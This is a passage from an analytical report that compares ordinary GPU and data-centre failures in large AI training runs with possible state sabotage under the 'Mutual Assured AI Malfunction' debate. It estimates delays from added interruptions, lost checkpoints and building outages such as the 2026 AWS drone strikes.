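Developers like these racks because they can split each layer of a model over 64 or more GPUs instead of eight. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*, examined what happens when one of the 64 fails and the other 63 can no longer do their share of the work. On a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, 0.1 percent is 33 GPUs. If each is in a different group, then

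33 × 64 = 2,112 GPUs, or 6.4 percent of the cluster,

are out of action. With groups of eight, the loss would be 0.8 percent. Arfeen and colleagues also mention a loss of nearly 10 percent, which is more than these groups alone can explain and may include other GPUs that had to wait.

Having 33 broken GPUs at once would be normal on such a cluster. Arfeen and colleagues simulated 15 days at Llama 3's failure rate, with hardware repairs that took three or five days. More than 0.1 percent of the GPUs were out of service 81 percent of the time. They propose letting a group with broken GPUs keep training on its remaining GPUs with a smaller share of the data, which limited the loss to 3 percent in their simulations.

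They expect racks to fail more often than the servers Meta used for Llama 3, because a rack has more memory and many more cables. None of the rates in this section can confirm that. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet done a large training run on the first generation of these racks, partly because of reliability problems.

Repairs may idle more GPUs even if the failure rate stays the same, because Kokolis and colleagues expect the unit of repair to change from a server to a rack. On a cluster of 98,000 GPUs with 28 failures a day, if each repair took one server out of service for one day (an invented figure), about 230 GPUs would be idle, or 0.2 percent of the cluster. Shutting down the whole rack each time would idle about 2,000 GPUs, or 2 percent, and the developer would need that many more spares.

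## Comparing sabotage with ordinary failure

A saboteur who only added ordinary interruptions would need to add a great many to delay a run noticeably. Losing spare servers, checkpoints or whole buildings can cause far longer delays, but the published records contain few such losses.

### The sabotage claim and its critics

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will disable a rival's AI project before it can make that rival dominant. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The three argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the threat already exists.

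*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm the state in other ways. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial, so it deters only if the developer expects it to work. MIRI doubts that it would work, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to the last good checkpoint, so an attack would set them back but not stop them. As a precedent, MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached.

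MIRI also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both but stopping neither. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and the results of such games mostly reflect what the players and organizers already believe about sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or move training to another one. A reply posted under their article defends the paper they criticize, arguing that large projects concentrate so much computing power that states are fully able to cripple them.

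In this exchange, both sides argue from general features of AI projects, such as how concentrated the hardware is. Neither cites data on how often training runs fail, how quickly they recover or how many spare servers developers keep.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, comes closest to a claim that failure records can test. Delaney counts Chinese sabotage as effective if it delays American AI development by at least six months, and gives a 60 percent chance that China would achieve this if it expected American superintelligence to disempower it. Combined with a 70 percent chance that China would expect this and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, the result is

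0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 25 percent.

These percentages are personal judgments. The six-month threshold is more useful here because it can be converted into a number of interruptions.

### If sabotage only adds ordinary interruptions

Llama 3's training run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days and lost at most 16.7 minutes per interruption on average. That upper limit assumes that the run lost 10 percent of its time, leaving 48.6 days of useful training, so it overstates what a saboteur could achieve.

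Suppose a saboteur doubles the 419 unexpected interruptions and leaves the 47 planned ones alone. The added interruptions take up

419 / 466 × 10 percent = 9 percent of the time.

That leaves 81 percent for training, so the same work takes

48.6 / 0.81 = 60 days,

six days more than before. If an interruption costs only nine minutes, the rough estimate based on Epoch AI's model of the run, the added delay is about three days.

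Halving the run's progress means cutting effective training time from 90 to 45 percent. The run then has to lose 55 percent of each day, or 792 minutes:

792 / 16.7 = 47 interruptions a day.

About nine of the 47 faults required each day would happen anyway. The saboteur has to cause the rest, about 39 a day for the 108 days that the run now takes, or about 4,200 in total. If faults occur at random, some will hit the job while it is still recovering from an earlier one, which raises the required number to between 60 and 70 a day.

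The table repeats the calculation for Meta's later job, which recovered faster.

| | Llama 3 | Meta's 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 54 days | about 74 days |
| Unexpected interruptions per day | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Time lost per interruption | at most 16.7 minutes | 4.7–7.8 minutes |
| Delay if unexpected interruptions double | up to 6 days | 2–4 days |
| Added interruptions per day that halve progress | at least 39 | 90–150 |

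The later job used twice as many GPUs as the earlier one, but a saboteur would need to add two to four times as many interruptions to halve its progress. A larger job gives a saboteur more parts to break, but that advantage disappears if the developer shortens recovery time enough.

To delay a run like Llama 3 by Delaney's six months, a saboteur would have to stretch 54 days of training to about 236. That would take roughly 60 extra interruptions a day for almost eight months, or about 14,000 in total. It would delay only one run, whereas Delaney's threshold applies to American AI development as a whole.

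Sabotage that halved Llama 3's progress would be hard to hide. It would raise the failure rate from 3.8 to about 23 per 1,000 server-days, and the worst 30-day average on Meta's research cluster RSC-1 was 17.5. Alibaba's older clusters had even higher rates, so 23 would not prove sabotage, but engineers used to seeing 3.8 would investigate. A saboteur who only doubled the rate might go unnoticed, but would delay the model by less than a week.

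Engineers would also respond to the added faults. They could save checkpoints more often, which would reduce the work repeated after each fault but not the restart time. If many of the faults had the same cause, engineers could remove it, as Meta did when it patched the driver bug behind most of RSC-1's failures in late 2023. The saboteur would then need a new cause to keep the fault rate up.

### Losses that recovery cannot quickly undo

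Ordinary interruptions cause little delay because the job has spare servers, a recent checkpoint and enough working processors to continue. The delay grows when the run loses one of these, whatever the reason.

A run that loses more servers than it has spares must wait for repairs or continue at a smaller size. Suppose a job on 1,024 servers has 60 spares, about the same share as Alibaba's reserve, and loses 100 servers at once. If technicians return 20 a day to service (the last two figures are invented), the job waits

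(100 − 60) / 20 = 2 days.

Software that can run with fewer replicas avoids most of this wait. If each replica needs 16 servers, the 984 working servers can hold 61 replicas instead of 64. The job loses 4.7 percent of its speed, which over two days amounts to a delay of just over two hours. The same damage can thus delay a run by two days or two hours, depending on the developer's software. Slow repairs widen the difference. On the SAKURAONE cluster in Japan, replacements from the vendor took days to weeks.

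If a run loses its recent checkpoints, the delay equals the age of the last good checkpoint plus the time to restart. A job that saves every 30 minutes would have to lose its last 336 checkpoints to fall back a week. If, on day 50, it lost every copy of its checkpoints, it would have to repeat all 50 days of training.

A developer with a corrupted checkpoint must return to the last good one, which loses little time only if the developer notices the damage soon. MIRI concedes that developers may not notice immediately. ByteDance's tests suggest that they may not notice at all without special checks, which weakens MIRI's argument. In those tests, monitoring the training loss caught only 16 percent of deliberately introduced hardware faults. A developer who discovers errors after they have spread for ten days loses those ten days plus the time needed to trace the fault.

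Copies outside the building limit the loss if the building itself is damaged. Each GPU in the Llama 3 run saved at most 4 gigabytes, so a full checkpoint was no larger than

16,384 × 4 gigabytes = 66 terabytes.

Sending a copy of the checkpoint elsewhere would take about an hour and a half, assuming a connection of 100 gigabits per second. A developer could easily do this once a day, and would then lose at most about a day of training, as long as the copy was sound.

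A run can also lose a fraction f of its processors and continue on the rest. It then runs at 1 − f of its former speed, so the remaining work takes 1/(1 − f) times as long. The table applies this formula to a 54-day run that loses processors on the first day and never gets them back.

| Capacity lost | Slowdown | Length of a 54-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.12 times | 61 days |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 72 days |
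| 50% | 2 times | 108 days |
| 90% | 10 times | 540 days |

The first row uses MIRI's figure for Stuxnet. Destroying 11 percent of the processors, with no replacements, would delay the run by about a week, roughly as much as doubling Llama 3's unexpected interruptions would. If the developer replaces the lost processors after T days, the delay is only f × T. For example, losing a quarter of the capacity for 20 days delays the run by five days.

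These figures apply only to a job that can continue on fewer processors. A job that needs every processor stops until it has enough again. The figures also leave out processors that the developer could take from other work. Llama 3 used about two thirds of a 24,000-GPU cluster, so Meta could in principle have lost about a third of the cluster and still trained at full speed by taking GPUs from its other projects.

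The developer may also stop the run as a precaution while engineers look for the cause of a suspicious fault. The delay is then the length of the halt, even if the damage is small. A one-week halt delays the run by 10,080 minutes, as much time as 600 of Llama 3's interruptions and more than Llama 3's run lost in 54 days.

Often the developer can continue training during the search. If the week's work turns out to be corrupted, the engineers discard it and lose about as much time as they would have by halting, and if it is sound, they lose nothing. A long halt therefore makes sense mainly when the developer fears something worse than lost time, such as further damage to the hardware or a model it can no longer trust. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use the model for sensitive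 purposes. Hardware failure records don't show how long such hesitation would last.

The threat of sabotage could also slow a project without any attack, because protective measures take time. Delaney notes that even a successful defense would require the United States to spend time, effort and money, which could help China catch up.

### How attacks differ from accidents

Most of these calculations treat failures as independent events. Meta's 32,000-GPU job averaged 9.2 interruptions a day. If interruptions were independent, the job would have 20 or more on about one day in two years, and 30 or more on one day in about 60,000 years. A developer who trusts this calculation would see little need for spares, but an adversary may be able to disable hundreds of servers on the same day.

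Accidental failures are not fully independent either, because servers share software, storage and cooling. Shared faults include BLOOM's full disks, the firmware bug in Meta's solid-state drives and the overheating in Shanghai. The training runs survived these with modest losses, which is some evidence that developers can also recover from deliberate faults in shared systems. But in the Meta and Shanghai cases the failures came a few at a time, so operators could keep up with repairs and replacements. An attack might cause the same number of failures within minutes. The losses from these accidents are therefore better treated as a lower limit on the harm from a shared fault than as typical.

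The records may also leave out the worst accidents, because developers mostly publish failure statistics for runs that produced a model. If a shared fault ruined a run, the developer might have abandoned it and reported nothing.

An adversary can also choose when to strike. Timing makes little difference for an ordinary interruption. If the job saves every half hour, striking just before a checkpoint adds only 15 minutes to the average loss. Timing matters more when spares are low or when staff are away, which made some recoveries on Lablup's cluster much slower. A state could also wait until two rival projects were close to finishing, when a delay of a few weeks might decide which finished first.

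The other difference is that an adversary can attack again. When engineers fix the cause of an accident, it usually stays fixed, which is partly why failure rates fall as a cluster matures. In autumn 2026, Data Center Dynamics's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reported a drone strike on a site in Vladimir belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. If attacks continue during repairs, the lost capacity takes longer to restore, and the delay of f × T keeps growing. However, the developer also learns from each attack and can protect the site better or move the work elsewhere.

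### Whole buildings out of service

The failure statistics from training runs do not include the loss of a building, but three incidents in 2026 show how long such a loss can last.

The most serious began in early March, when Iranian drones damaged three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). AWS said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and that fighting the fires caused water damage (Fortune, 2026). At the end of April, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs there to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

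In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE availability zones (groups of data centers meant to fail separately). *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline six months after the first strikes. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (Arab News, 2026) confirms that the affected sites in both countries were still down.

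Spreading data over several zones in Bahrain did not keep customers safe either. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) cites AWS's explanation that the damage there affected several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Christian (2026) had already written in April, in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, that the usual redundancy failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. A copy of a training run's checkpoint in a neighboring building may therefore not survive an attack on the region.

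The outage did not necessarily delay everyone who used these sites by six months. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other regions. A large training run is far harder to move than a website or a database, because it needs tens of thousands of connected processors, which are probably already in use. The run would be delayed by the time needed to redo any training since its last copy was saved outside the region, plus the time the developer needed to free up another cluster.

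The incident closest to AI training happened at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses to train and run its models. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reports that winter weather in early 2026 disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for multiple days. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* also reports a multi-day outage but describes Abilene as a two-building campus at the time, with six more to come, so the "several buildings" may include some that were not yet in use.

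An outage at Abilene would now affect far more computing power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that by November 2026 the site had the capacity of about a million H100 GPUs. Three days offline (an assumed length) would cost

1,019,000 × 72 hours = 73 million GPU-hours,

about three and a half times as many as Llama 3 used in its 54 days. A run that depended on the site would still finish only about three days late if nothing was permanently damaged.

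On June 9, 2026, a fire at a data center in Delhi led to an emergency shutdown of network equipment used by Google. Google sent traffic through other sites, and The Pioneer's *Google Cloud services hit by disruptions after fire at Delhi data centre* (2026) describes the result as a partial loss of service. ServerNews' *Индийские клиенты Google Cloud уже неделю мирятся со сбоями сети* (2026, in Russian) reports that connections were still slower than normal almost a week later. Two weeks after the fire, businesses that had stored critical data in the building feared they had lost much of it, according to Business Today's *Delhi data centre fire raises fears of data loss, disrupts cloud services* (2026).

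| Site | Cause | Length of disruption | Link to AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bahrain and part of the UAE | Drone strikes | More than six months | None reported |
| Stargate, Abilene | Winter weather, cooling failure | Multiple days | OpenAI trained models there |
| Third-party data center, Delhi | Fire | Network still impaired after almost a week | None reported |

No report identifies a training run that any of these outages interrupted. Abilene is the most likely case, but nothing published shows which jobs were running there, whether OpenAI moved them, or how much work it had to repeat. Estimates of how long losing a building would delay a large run therefore depend on calculation.

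Such incidents may be getting more common. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* cites figures from the Energy Incident Register. But developers have built many new data centers since 2024, so the risk to any single building may have grown less than the total number of incidents.

Spreading a run over several buildings reduces the harm from losing one. Meta's 98,000-GPU test had 12 replicas in four buildings. If each building held three, losing a building would remove a quarter of the capacity, and work would take a third longer until Meta replaced the lost capacity. This assumes the other buildings kept their power and network connections and the software could handle losing three replicas at once, though Meta's test removed only one.

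### A model of strikes on national computing capacity

In a 2026 model of military strikes on AI computing capacity, the delays are much longer, at roughly one to five years. The model assumes far larger attacks, on several dozen sites including major data centers and chip factories. It starts from forecasts of how much computing power the United States and China will have and how quickly their algorithms will improve. It then removes part of that computing power and calculates how much later each country could train an AI system of a given capability.

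Destroying existing processors delays a country less than one might expect, because countries keep adding new ones. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 units of computing power and plans to double its total every year. A strike destroys 90 units, but the country still adds new units as planned. After one year it has 110 units instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind schedule. After two years it has 310 instead of 400 and is between four and five months behind.

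The strike model shows the same pattern. Destroying up to 90 percent of current capacity has little effect on the long-term schedule, while attacks on chip production can cause much longer delays because they reduce future supply. Continually destroying new capacity as it comes online delays a country most. But no scenario with attacks in the last year before superintelligence produced a delay of more than three years. Governments could also cancel much of the delay by giving most of the surviving processors to their leading developer.

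These results are not directly comparable with the time a run loses to interruptions. Failure records measure how long one job takes on a cluster that engineers keep repairing. The strike model estimates when a country will reach a certain capability, which may take several generations of models and clusters. A run that permanently lost 90 percent of its processors would take ten times as long, yet the country in the example is less than a year behind. The country would presumably abandon the damaged run and start another on new machines.

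Estimates of the delay from ordinary interruptions are based on hundreds of recorded events, while the strike model depends on forecasts of chip production and algorithmic progress. The model also assumes that the attacked country keeps building at full speed. If investors stopped paying for new data centers after an attack, the delay could be longer than the model estimates.

A delay of one to five years would easily exceed Delaney's six-month threshold, but a state could achieve it only by openly attacking a rival's territory. Wildeford and Delaney argue that fear of escalation, possibly to nuclear war, could deter such attacks. The model leaves out covert sabotage of individual training runs, which MAIM's proponents expect states to try first.
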